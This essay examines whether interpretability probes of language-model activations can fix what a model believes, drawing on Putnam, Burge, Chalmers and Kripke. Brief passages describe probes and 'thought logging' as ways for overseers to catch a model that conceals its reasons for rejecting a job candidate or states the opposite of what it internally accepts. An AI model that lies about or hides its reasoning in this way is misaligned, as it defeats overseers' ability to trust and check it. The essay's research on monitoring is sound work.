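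Externalists need not hold that thoughts are located outside people, although Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head" suggests it. A portrait hangs on the wall, even though its being a portrait of Anna depends on who sat for it. A review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the slogan misleading for this reason. On Burge's view, the content is in the head, and external reality partly determines which content it is. The vehicle, meaning the state that carries the content, can also be entirely internal.

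Andy Clark and David Chalmers hold that part of a person's thinking can happen outside the skull, for instance in a notebook they rely on as memory. Rainey's *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* discusses this idea alongside those of Putnam and Burge. But Clark and Chalmers's view is about where a thought's vehicle (the physical state that carries its content) is located, while Putnam and Burge's is about what determines that content, and someone could accept either view and reject the other.

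Externalists can also accept that internal states matter. Because Oscar and his counterpart are alike inside, they both reach for a glass when they are thirsty. And Oscar normally has to change internally to go from believing that the lake is full to believing that it is dry.

### The argument against probing

Applied to a language model, the argument runs as follows:

1. Once researchers have fitted a probe, the activation alone fixes its reading. Equal activations give equal readings.
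2. The activation alone does not fix wide content, the kind that depends partly on environment, community or history. Two models could have the same activation and still differ in the content of that state.
3. Two models could therefore give the same reading and differ in content.
4. So a reading alone cannot settle which belief a state is.

The probe's reading is r = f(h), where h is the activation. The content is c = g(h, e), where e stands for the relevant facts about the surroundings. If g(h, e₁) and g(h, e₂) differ, no function of h alone can give the right answer for both. This holds whether f is a weighted sum or a deep neural network, so a more powerful probe would not help. More internal data would not help either, because h could stand for every weight and activation in the model.

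*Making AI Intelligible* opens with a story about this limit. A bank's neural network gives a customer called Lucie a credit score of 550, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's connections and the calculations for her case, but these don't answer her question. The bank comes closer when it explains that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor. With other training data, the same starting network could have ended up evaluating people's political affiliation.

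### Two pairs of duplicate models

Exact human duplicates exist only in fiction, but anyone can duplicate a language model by copying a file. Two developers could also arrive at the same weights separately if they trained with the same initial weights and arithmetic, on the same text in the same order.

Suppose every text written on Earth before 1750 has a letter-for-letter duplicate on Twin Earth. A developer on each planet trains a model on that planet's copy of the texts, in exactly the same way. The two models then have the same weights and the same activation at the end of "there is water in the lake", so a probe gives 0.97 on both planets. But the texts on Earth were about H2O, and those on Twin Earth were about XYZ. If a model's states are about what its training texts were about, the state on Earth has the content that there is H2O in the lake (under the name "water", since the texts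 predate the chemical formula), and the state on Twin Earth has the content that there is XYZ in the lake.

Accuracy scores would not reveal this difference. Each planet's lake contains the liquid its own people call water, so both researchers label the sentence "true" and count the reading as correct. The example works only if the archive ends before the rise of chemistry. Modern writers on Earth often mention H2O, while those on Twin Earth would write about XYZ, so modern archives would differ and models trained on them would probably have different weights. The argument therefore applies only where a difference in the surroundings has not affected the training text.

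Burge's patient is a case where the difference does affect accuracy. Suppose communities A and B have again written exactly the same texts. Doctors in A use "arthritis" only for joints, and doctors in B also use it for ailments of the thigh, but none of them has written this down. A model trained on the texts learns that arthritis causes pain and stiffness in many parts of the body. For "arthritis can occur in the thigh", a probe gives 0.9 in both communities, although the sentence is true only in B.

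| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, weights and activation | Same | Same |
| Probe reading | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| What "arthritis" applies to | Inflamed joints | Inflamed joints and some other ailments |
| The sentence is | False | True |
| The reading "true" is | Wrong | Right |

Suppose a test has 200 statements about illness, and the truth of ten of them depends on this difference. A probe that labels those ten "true" and classifies the other 190 correctly will score 95% in A and 100% in B, even though the probe and the model are the same in both places. A researcher in A will report that the model has a false belief about arthritis, while a researcher in B will report that it has a true belief about something else.

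This example is less realistic for language models than for people. Burge remarks that any dictionary could have corrected his patient's mistake, and a model trained on much of the internet has processed many dictionaries. Similar cases are more likely with rare words, local usages and words like "chicory", which has both of its meanings in the training text. If an American and a Briton type the same question about chicory into copies of the same model, they produce the same activations, whichever plant each has in mind.

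### What the experimenter brings to the reading

The argument assumes that an activation fixes the probe's reading. One could reply that the environment already helps determine the reading, because the experimenter fitted the probe to labels that record facts about the world.

Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022), in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, distinguish two phases of decoding a brain scan, a training phase with labels and a testing phase without them. Probing has the same two phases. They count only the testing phase as a possible case of mind reading, and they require that the algorithm's input in that phase be only neural data. A case that also used behavioral clues, such as how quickly someone pressed a button, would not count. The premise about probes is also a claim about the testing phase, and it is true of that phase.

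Labels from the training phase also do little to separate duplicates. On Earth and Twin Earth, the researchers would give the same sentences the same labels and so train the same probe. In communities A and B, the labels could differ if the training statements included some about arthritis in the thigh. The researchers might then fit different probes to identical models and get different readings, but only because they had labelled the statements differently. The probe in A would have learned to correct the model on arthritis, so it would not help anyone find out what the model believes.

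The test sentence matters more than the labels in determining which belief a researcher attributes to the model. A probe outputs a single number, such as 0.97, which doesn't specify what the belief is about. When a researcher reports that the model believes there is water in the lake, the content of that belief comes from interpreting the test sentence as ordinary English. Claims about a model's beliefs have therefore always depended on this interpretation as well as the probe's output. This is harmless in the usual experiments, because the researcher wrote the sentence and knows which language community it belongs to.

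This matters more when nobody has written the thought down, as when a model conceals its reasons for rejecting a job candidate. A useful probe would then have to identify the content as well as classify it. Chalmers describes an early attempt by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt. One of their probes detects names in a text, another detects countries, and a third works out which name goes with which country, so the output is a whole proposition such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The labels supply part of that content, because the researchers decided that a certain pattern should count as "Italy". The probe would still output "Italy" for a duplicate model from a world where "Italy" is the name of a different country.

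### Is content really wide?

Philosophers who think the thinker's internal state fixes all content reject the other premise. On their view, a complete enough reading of a model's internal states could in principle establish what it believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists John Searle and Noam Chomsky among those who reject the externalists' reasoning. Others accept wide content but say that thoughts have narrow content too. They can accept the argument against probing for wide content and say that a probe might still reveal narrow content.

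McKinsey's *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* argues that Burge's example comes nowhere near showing what both its supporters and its critics have taken it to show. One could object that the patient has a personal concept that covers thighs as well as joints. He would then have the same belief in both communities, and it could be true in both. But the patient's reaction to the doctor counts against this, because he concludes that he was wrong about arthritis. If he had been using his own concept, he could have said that the doctor meant something else by the word.

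McKinsey argues that externalism has an absurd consequence. Oscar can know without observing the world that he is thinking that water is wet. If he can also work out by philosophy that nobody could have this thought unless water existed, he can conclude that water exists, which surely he could only learn by observation. A common reply is that the thought experiments show only that contact with water is enough for thoughts about it and that contact with XYZ alone is not, which leaves open whether water is necessary. Burge himself suggested that an isolated thinker in a world without water might arrive at the concept by theorizing about H2O molecules.

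These disputes are unsettled, but the argument against probing requires only that some content is wide. The case of elms and beeches makes that hard to deny. Putnam could not tell the two trees apart, so if no content were wide, he could not have said anything about elms in particular.

The argument has a more serious problem when it is applied to models instead of people. Putnam and Burge started with thinkers whose words plainly meant something, and then asked what determined the meaning. The examples with duplicate models rest on the assumption that a model's states are about the world and get their content from the people who wrote the text, so they do not rule out the possibility that those states have no content at all.

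A difference in content may not matter for a given purpose. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982), Putnam says that he would translate the Twin Earth sentence "There is a glass of water on the table" with the same English words. Whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. Someone who wants to know whether a model is lying about a glass of water on the table can usually ignore the difference between water and XYZ.

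### What a reading is still evidence for

The conclusion that a reading cannot settle content alone is easy to inflate into the claim that it gives no evidence about content. A rule of probability shows how far apart they are. The odds between two hypotheses after a reading equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the reading is on one hypothesis than on the other:

P(H2O | reading) / P(XYZ | reading) = [P(reading | H2O) / P(reading | XYZ)] × [P(H2O) / P(XYZ)]

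Duplicate models give the same reading whether their text was about H2O or XYZ. The fraction in the first square brackets is therefore 1, and the reading does not change the odds between H2O and XYZ. It can, however, greatly change the odds that the model treats "there is water in the lake" as true.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher is 99% sure the training text came from Earth and has no idea whether the model treats the sentence as true. Suppose also that the probe outputs "true" in 90% of cases where the model treats the sentence as true and in 10% of cases where it does not.

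| Text about | Model treats the sentence as true | Probability before | Probability after the reading "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | Yes | 0.495 | 0.891 |
| H2O | No | 0.495 | 0.099 |
| XYZ | Yes | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| XYZ | No | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The probability that the model treats the sentence as true rises from 50% to 90%. The probability that the text was about H2O stays at 99%, and it was high to begin with only because the researcher knew which planet the text came from. A reading is thus good evidence on one question and none at all on the other. (The 90% and 10% are where the problems of the previous section come in, since a probe that detects common belief or ease of verification might not deserve them.)

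People who decode brain scans already work this way. Rainey mentions experiments that reconstructed film clips from viewers' brain activity, and others that produced a rough text of a podcast someone was hearing. Rainey prefers to call this "mental state prediction" rather than mind reading, and applies the duplicate argument to brains to explain why. If a decoder output "gold" for a visitor from a Twin Earth with different gold, it would misidentify the visitor's thought. But the predictions succeed, presumably because the researcher and the person in the scanner share a planet and a language, so the researcher doesn't need to check what "gold" refers to.

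If externalism doesn't make brain scans worthless as evidence about thoughts, it doesn't make probes worthless either. But it is much less clear what counts as a model's environment than what counts as a person's. We know what it means to hold a person's environment fixed, because we know that the person in the scanner drinks water and talks to other people. A model's environment might be the places the training text describes, the people who wrote it, or the users who type questions today.

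### Knowing one's own thoughts

The duplicate argument also seems to apply to introspection. When Oscar considers what he is thinking, he finds nothing that his counterpart would not also find. If access to his internal states is not enough to settle what he is thinking, Oscar apparently needs chemical evidence to know what he believes about water. Many philosophers would find that absurd, so the problem tests whether externalism limits probes or just sets too high a standard for any way of knowing a thought.

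The usual example is slow switching. In *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, someone moves Smith from Earth to Twin Earth without his knowledge. At first his thoughts involving the word "water" are still about H2O, but after he has spent some years drinking XYZ and talking to the locals, they are about XYZ. The two kinds of thought feel the same to Smith, so he doesn't notice the change, and it seems that he can't know which liquid he is thinking about.

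Burge answered this in 1988 by examining people's judgments about their current thoughts. The lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) quote his example: "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration." Making the judgment makes it true, because a person has to think the thought in order to make the judgment. When Smith judges that he is thinking that water is wet, he uses his thought about water to make that judgment. His surroundings affect the content of "water" in the same way in both, so the content can't differ between them. Burge also draws a comparison with perception. A person can know by looking that there is a barn ahead without first establishing all the conditions that make seeing barns possible, and should likewise be able to know what they are thinking without first establishing all the conditions that make the thought possible.

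Paul Boghossian replied in 1989 with an argument about memory. Suppose Smith learns that he has been switched back and forth, but not when. He can't say whether he was thinking about H2O or XYZ a year ago, even though he has forgotten nothing since then. Boghossian concludes that Smith never knew. Boghossian also points out that Burge's account covers little, since judging that one has a fear or a long-standing belief does not make the judgment true.

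Boghossian argued more generally that every explanation of self-knowledge faces problems, whether it bases that knowledge on inference, inner observation or nothing at all. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review *Content and Justification* says he did not think we could accept that people don't know their own minds, but he still thinks nobody has explained how they could if externalism is true. Gallegos (2015), in *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism are Compatible*, says that many philosophers have found ways to block the memory argument. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, objects that both sides have ignored what scientists know about memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* reports that critics of Burge doubt whether a judgment counts as knowledge just because it can't be false.

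Burge's explanation doesn't apply directly to probes, because Smith's judgment contains the thought it is about, whereas a reading of 0.97 contains nothing about water. But a researcher's report can get the content right in a similar way. An Earth researcher in 1750 who reported that Oscar believed there was water in the lake would have been right without knowing any chemistry, because the researcher's word "water" and Oscar's got their content from the same lakes and the same community. Similarly, if a model's states inherit their content from its training text, a researcher who describes them in the language of that text automatically uses words with the right content. The report can go wrong when the researcher's words and the training text come from different communities, as when an American reports what a British model believes about chicory.

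Boghossian's problem about memory also has a counterpart for language models. Chalmers proposes that interpretability researchers work towards "thought logging", a system that would list an AI's beliefs, goals and other attitudes from moment to moment. Suppose a model's users gradually change what they mean by a word while its weights stay fixed. The log will then give the same sentence the same reading in the first year and the tenth. If the content of the model's states depends on what its users mean, two identical entries record different beliefs, and studying the log won't show where the change took place. Noting the date and the users would solve this for the log, as it would for Smith.

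### Chalmers's three ways to accommodate externalism

Chalmers takes externalism seriously as an objection to inferring attitudes from a system's computations, and he outlines three responses. One is to give the interpreter facts about the environment as well, such as the fact that a duplicate model's text came from Earth, or from community A. Chalmers thinks this is difficult because it is not obvious in advance how to specify the environment, and some of the facts may be unknown. In 1750 nobody could have supplied the chemistry of water, and an interpreter today may likewise not know what distinguishes different things that people call by the same word.

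Another response is to look only for narrow content. Chalmers has argued elsewhere that all mental states have narrow content, and he thinks it may be enough for many of interpreters' purposes. The two models trained on text from before 1750 would then share a content, and we should expect the probe to give identical readings for them. This response requires a workable account of narrow content for language models.

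The compromise is to use facts about the environment when they are available, and otherwise to use descriptions that depend less on the environment. Instead of "water", the interpreter could write "the clear liquid around here", and Chalmers thinks such substitutions usually lose little explanatory power. That seems right for people, since both Oscars drink from the lake because they take it to contain the clear liquid around here. But a language model has no obvious "here", because the servers that run it may be far from any lake in its training text. Putnam also had the same idea of an elm as of a beech, so a description based on what he knew about the trees would not distinguish his beliefs about elms from his beliefs about beeches. The interpreter could distinguish them by writing "the trees people call elms", but only by mentioning the people who use the word.

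## Content fixed inside the model: narrow content, inference and structure

If internal duplicates share some kind of content, a probe that reads only the inside of a model could in principle find it. Most philosophers who believe in such narrow content accept that Oscar thinks about H2O and his counterpart on Twin Earth about XYZ, but hold that the two men also share a content, which explains why they act alike. It is hard to say what that content is and which facts inside a thinker determine it. In a language model, the main candidates for those facts are the inferences the model makes and the structure of its activations.

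### What the two Oscars share

One proposal starts from the function c = g(h, e), where the content c depends on the internal state h and the environment e. Fixing h and leaving e open gives a rule that assigns a wide content to each environment. Oscar's state gives a thought about H2O where the lakes contain H2O and a thought about XYZ where they contain XYZ. His counterpart's state follows the same rule, so the rule is narrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, Stephen White and Jerry Fodor proposed versions of this in the 1980s. But such a rule is neither true nor false by itself. If a lake is full of XYZ, Oscar is wrong to think it contains water and his counterpart is right, though their states follow the same rule.

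Chalmers instead takes a narrow content to be a function from scenarios to truth values. A scenario is a complete way the world might turn out to be, as far as anyone could tell without experience, and it specifies who the thinker is and what time it is. To evaluate a thought at a scenario, one supposes that things really are that way and works out whether the thought is true. If it turns out that the lakes and taps have always contained XYZ, then there is water in the lakes, and the chemists were wrong about what water is. This differs from asking what would have been true if the lakes had contained XYZ instead of the H2O they actually contain. On Putnam's view, they would then have contained no water.

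In the values for "there is water in the lake", the local liquid is the clear one that falls as rain and comes out of the taps where the thinker lives.

| Local liquid | In the lake | Shared narrow content | Oscar's wide content | His counterpart's wide content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | H2O | true | true | false |
| XYZ | XYZ | true | false | true |
| H2O | XYZ | false | false | true |
| XYZ | H2O | false | true | false |
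| Either | Nothing | false | false | false |

The narrow content is true whenever the lake contains the local liquid, whatever that is. The two models trained on matching archives from before 1750 would both have this content at the end of the sentence, and the probe's reading of 0.97 would apply to the same content on both planets.

### Objections to narrow content

It seems impossible to state a narrow content in ordinary language. "There is water in the lake" fails because the English word "water" refers to H2O. "There is clear, drinkable liquid in the lake" is better, but "liquid" and "lake" may have wide contents too, and so may any words that replace them. Chalmers therefore describes scenarios only in terms for which no Twin Earth case can be constructed, and critics doubt that there are enough such terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating narrowness as a matter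 of degree, so that a content is narrower the more the surroundings would have to change before it changed. That is probably good enough for an overseer, who needs a content that stays the same across realistic differences in surroundings rather than every conceivable one.

Ordinary belief reports also don't describe narrow content. "Oscar believes that water is wet" is true of Oscar and false of his counterpart. Many defenders accept this and use narrow content for a different purpose. In an example by Saul Kripke, Pierre grows up in France believing what he would express as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to England, learns English without translating, and comes to believe "London is not pretty", without realizing that both names refer to the same city. His beliefs have contradictory wide contents, but he has made no error of reasoning. If the narrow contents differ, that explains why.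 The philosopher Robert Stalnaker replies that the world as Pierre sees it may depend on his surroundings as much as the words that report his beliefs do, so the example doesn't show that any content is narrow.

Another argument for narrow content is that people's surroundings can affect what they do only by changing their internal states, so content that explains behavior must be internal too. Burge replies that psychology can classify states by their surroundings even though causes act locally. For example, we distinguish a heart from a similar organ that pumps waste, even if a surgeon could swap them.

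Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne raise a more technical objection. They imagine a man whose brain is perfectly symmetrical. The left half thinks "Kit is human" about a person standing on his left, and the right half thinks the same about a waxwork on his right. The two thoughts are internally alike, so they have the same narrow content, but only one is true. This case is easy to produce with language models, since two users can type "Kit is human" into copies of one model, one about a friend and the other about a waxwork. The obvious repair is to evaluate the content relative to a conversation as well as a scenario. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that such repairs face new counterexamples until truth is relative to each individual thought, a result Chalmers thinks might be acceptable. For models the drawback seems small, since a log can record which conversation an activation came from.

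### Content from inference

Chalmers's function describes what a narrow content is, but not what gives a state that content. According to inferential-role theories, a state gets its content from its part in reasoning. Suppose a thinker has a mental symbol *, tends to accept P*Q after accepting P and Q, and tends to accept both P and Q after accepting P*Q. Then * presumably means "and", and we can establish this without any facts about the thinker's surroundings.

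Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied the idea to language models in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They argue that meaning comes from the relations between a system's internal states, so one has to examine those relations to tell whether a model has it, and can't tell from the architecture, training data or training objective. Concepts that refer to nothing, such as those of witches and phlogiston, give the view some support. The philosopher Gabriel Segal points out that people have reasoned with these concepts, and that the concepts explain some of what those people did.

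If Piantadosi and Hill are right that content comes from inferential role, the usual truth probe can't identify it, because the probe is applied to single activations. An inferential role consists of transitions between many states, and those transitions depend on the weights, so a single activation doesn't show what the model would infer from it.

The inferential-role theory works less well for "lake" than for "and". The inference rules for "and" settle whether "P and Q" is true, given the truth or falsity of P and of Q. The inference from "this is a lake" to "this is a body of water" only connects one sentence to another, without settling when either is true. Ned Block, who set out the approach in 1986, left open whether an inferential role is itself a kind of content. Inferential roles also seem to change whenever beliefs do. A little extra training might therefore change the content of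 nearly every state in a model, so that readings of those states taken before and after the training would not be comparable.

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) accept that models have no representations of an external world and propose a consensus theory of truth for them. Their theory comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom inferential roles depend on norms among language users, so two internally identical models could still differ in content. The theory would also make it hard to distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects what people agree on.

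### Maps inside models

Structure is another way to connect internal states to the world. A set of states corresponds structurally to a domain if there is an assignment f of states to things in the domain such that a relation R(a, b) holds between two states exactly when a corresponding relation S(f(a), f(b)) holds between the things assigned to them. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, certain cells are each active in a particular place, and cells for neighboring places tend to excite each other. According to some theories of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short path.

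The best-known evidence of such maps in language models comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 models, saved the activation at each name's last token, and fitted probes, which are weighted sums of the activation's values, to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for dates. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average, so a perfect probe gets 1 and one that does no better than guessing the average gets 0.

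| Predicted from the name | Example | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location in the world | Caspian Sea | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location in the United States | Fenway Park | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location in New York City | Borden Avenue Bridge | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death | Cleopatra | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date | "Bohemian Rhapsody" | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Date of a news headline | Pilgrims arriving in Mecca | 0.564 | 0.746 |

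Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network barely helped, so the information is in a format that a weighted sum can read. But a probe can reach a high R² even if the model has no detailed map. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reanalyzed the data for world places and historical figures. A predictor that assigned each place its country's average coordinates scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the best probe. Within countries, the positions predicted from Llama-2-7B had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude.

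Barenholtz also fitted probes to static word vectors, lists of numbers that summarize which other words a word tends to appear near. These probes scored 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates, even though static vectors involve no processing of the name in context. Probes on vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, where it is already settled which London is meant, reached 0.79, against about 0.89 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. Llama's median error was still much lower, at 758 km against 2,448 km. On year of death, the entry vectors scored 0.80 and Llama 0.82.

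So text statistics alone contain a rough map. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), this is because how often two place names occur together depends mostly on the distance between the places, and likewise for dates. The paper proves that this pattern produces maps and timelines in simple word-vector models, and finds similar geometry in larger models. A probe can score well above zero even on a network that has learned nothing. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a probe for the locations of Manhattan intersections scored 0.988 on a trained model, and 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude on one with random weights.

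### Whether models use the maps

There is good evidence that models use this structure for dates. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7b whose activity tracks release dates. Holding it at different values changed the model's predictions of the decade in which a famous song, a film and a book were released. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, fitted a curve through the same model's activations, with release dates advancing along the curve. Adding the point for a target year to the activation at the end of a work's title made the model more likely to give a year close to the target. This worked best at layers 8 and 14, depending on the work's age, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards.

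The results for places are more mixed. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, changed the activations of city names in GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and asked it to name each city's country. When they pushed an activation so that a probe would place the city further from its true location, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Pushing it closer raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, perhaps because the model was already doing as well as it could. But a large enough push in many other directions might also ruin an activation, and Chen and colleagues report a comparison with random noise only for another test, in which a separate classifier predicted the country.

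Findings on spatial relations between objects also conflict. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), steering succeeded in all 100 trials for the relation "above". *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that probes for spatial variables reached an R² of at most 0.40 and that the models' decisions depended only weakly on this information.

### Williams's two conditions

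Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a structure that mirrors part of the world must meet two conditions to represent it. The first is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing must depend on the relation that does the mirroring. If the shades of a person's neurons happened to mirror some pattern in the environment, they would not represent it, because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's shade. The second is success relevance, which requires that the system do better at its tasks because its structure matches that part of the world. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in a far galaxy. Even if the brain's processing depends on the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids does not help explain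 how the frog catches flies.

Modell's experiment provides substantial, though not conclusive, evidence of causal sensitivity for dates. It doesn't settle success relevance, because the year people write next to a song's title is usually the year the song came out. A match with the text might therefore explain the model's success just as well as a match with history.

Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two. Writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the common pairings more closely, and compare how much each change improves performance. The right measure of performance depends on the model's task. Williams thinks a model with only pretraining succeeds when it gives probable text, whereas human feedback can make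 true answers the goal. Chen and colleagues adjusted only the match with real geography, and they scored purely pretrained models against the true countries, which is the wrong standard on this view. Williams concludes that learning only from text doesn't prevent a model from representing the world, but that nobody has yet shown that structural correspondences make any model do so. That seems a fair reading of the later experiments too.

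### Three cities with their labels moved

Conditions are needed even though a map of thousands of places looks so specific. The mathematician Max Newman gave the reason in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell. Russell had held that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman objected that any collection with enough members has any structure you like, since you can always define a relation that fits.

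Take three internal states with the values 3, 2 and 1 along some direction. On the natural reading they stand for Paris, Rome and Madrid, and a higher value means further north. Now move each label along by one:

| State | Value | Natural reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | Paris | Rome |
| b | 2 | Rome | Madrid |
| c | 1 | Madrid | Paris |

Under the shifted reading, a higher value no longer means further north, because Paris, the northernmost of the three cities, has the lowest value. But we can define a new relation, "north*", that holds only from Rome to Madrid, from Rome to Paris and from Madrid to Paris. The three values mirror north* exactly as well as they mirrored north.

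Putnam extended this to a whole language in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Suppose "Paris" refers to Rome, "Rome" to Madrid, "Madrid" to Paris, and "north of" to a correspondingly shifted relation, north*. Then "Paris is north of Rome" means that Rome is north* of Madrid, which is still true, and "Madrid is north of Rome" means that Paris is north* of Madrid, which is still false. Putnam showed that one can reinterpret a language's words like this without changing the truth value of any sentence in any possible world. Every label in a truth probe's training data therefore stays correct under the shifted reading, so even a probe with perfect accuracy supports that reading exactly as much as the natural one.

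Narrow content of Chalmers's kind stays the same under this change, because it assigns truth values to whole thoughts and the change preserves those values. But it doesn't determine which city each part of a thought is about. Newman's point raises a more serious problem. The three states also match Ann, Ben and Carl in order of height, and "Ann is taller than Ben" is true in different scenarios from "Paris is north of Rome". So structure alone doesn't determine even the truth values of whole thoughts.

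### Possible remedies

Adding more structure rules out wrong assignments only if we already know which relation in the world each internal relation stands for. For example, there are six ways to assign three internal states to three cities, and only one preserves the real relation of being further north. With thousands of places and several relations, a wrong assignment would almost certainly fail to preserve them all. But the shifted reading changes the relations together with the cities, so the added structure doesn't rule it out.

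Gurnee and Tegmark met a practical version of this problem when they refitted their probes with one country at a time left out of the training data. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the middle of the map but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into latitude and longitude. If so, the probe gets the conversion from its training labels.

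The philosopher David Lewis responded to Putnam by excluding artificial relations such as north*. On his view, words refer to reasonably natural things and properties where they can. This rules out the interpretation with shifted cities, but "taller than" and the relation of occurring often in the same texts are no less natural than "north of". The second is the serious rival for language models. Naturalness also can't favor our Paris over the Paris on Twin Earth, so the structure isn't about our Paris in particular. Someone who wants narrow content may be happy with that.

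Another suggestion is that if models with different designs and training data all develop the same structure, that structure must reflect reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that agreement between models doesn't determine what any of their states represent. They also cite a 2026 study in which many reported similarities between models disappeared once the researchers controlled for chance matches, which become more common as models grow.

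Williams's conditions work best against Newman's objection. Causal sensitivity excludes internal relations that play no part in the processing, but it doesn't exclude the shifted reading, which keeps the internal relation and changes only what it stands for. Success relevance rules out the asteroids, and it could rule out Ann, Ben and Carl, because their heights don't explain why a model answers geography questions well. However, whether an answer succeeds depends on the task, the training and the facts, all of which lie outside the model's current internal state. Two identical models with different histories could then differ in content, so the content is not narrow.

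### A truth probe aimed at narrow content

Suppose narrow content exists anyway and a truth probe is meant to detect it. A reading of 0.97 for "there is water in the lake" would then be evidence that the model accepts the content in the table above that is true whenever the lake contains the local liquid.

The reading would not show whether the model is right, because that also depends on the model's surroundings. In the arthritis example, the two models share the same narrow content, but it is false in community A's scenario and true in community B's.

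High accuracy would not identify the content either, because a narrow content has a value at every scenario and ordinary labels give its value only at the actual one. To learn more, a researcher could put a supposition in the prompt and then probe a sentence that follows it. If the prompt says that the lakes and taps have always contained XYZ, the reading for "there is water in the lake" should stay high and the reading for "water is H2O" should drop. A modern model might respond differently from one trained on texts from before 1750, because its training texts include modern chemistry, and that difference would also be informative. But the suppositions are also sentences, so the results would show how the model's acceptance of some sentences depends on others. This is close to an inferential role, and Putnam's relabelling would leave all of these results unchanged.

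This may be enough for catching lies. Relabelling changes what sentences are about but preserves which of them contradict each other. If a probe reliably shows that a model accepts "the candidate is qualified" while it writes "the candidate is not qualified", the two conflict on every reading that treats "not" as negation. An overseer can detect that conflict without settling what the model's states refer to, but would have to settle it to know what the model is lying about.

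## Reference through other people's words

A model's internal structure doesn't settle whether its state for "Paris" is about Paris, Rome or only text. Externalists look to the word's history for the answer, since people used "Paris" for a particular city long before any model processed it. If that history is enough, it also answers the challenge of absent content, the worry that a model trained only on text has no states about the world at all. Two well-known stories, one about an ant and one about an octopus, illustrate this worry.

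### The ant and the octopus

In *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam imagines an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not mean to draw anyone, so Putnam concludes that the trail does not depict him. The same goes for a trail that spells his name.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare a version of this story with an ordinary text message. Ants at a picnic form the shape "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend called Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this, while the ants have said nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen ask which of the two a language model's output resembles.

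The octopus comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one castaway will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that person's place. When the other castaway describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus replies plausibly with a friendly remark like those that followed similar news before. Then a bear attacks, and the castaway asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

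This prediction about what text-only systems can do has not held up. Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, because their training text contains far more about both than the cable carried. But Bender and Koller also claim that a system that receives only form (the shapes of words and their order) can't learn what the words stand for, because the same form fits many different relations between words and the world. Good performance doesn't refute this claim. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the claim is about learning, and that Bender and Koller did not directly consider whether such a system's output could still mean something.

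### Luke and the chain of uses

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke explains a name's reference by the chain of speakers who passed the name on. His account replaced the view, once held by many philosophers, that a name refers to whatever best fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and others learn it from them. A speaker at the far end of the chain still refers to the person who was named. Someone who once heard of Richard Feynman in the marketplace, and knows only that he is a famous physicist, can thus talk about Feynman.

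Luke knows even less, since Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that he had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Gödel is the only person who fits Luke's belief. If beliefs determined reference, Luke's message would be a true claim about Gödel. But the message is false, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano, whom he has never met and couldn't tell apart from Gödel.

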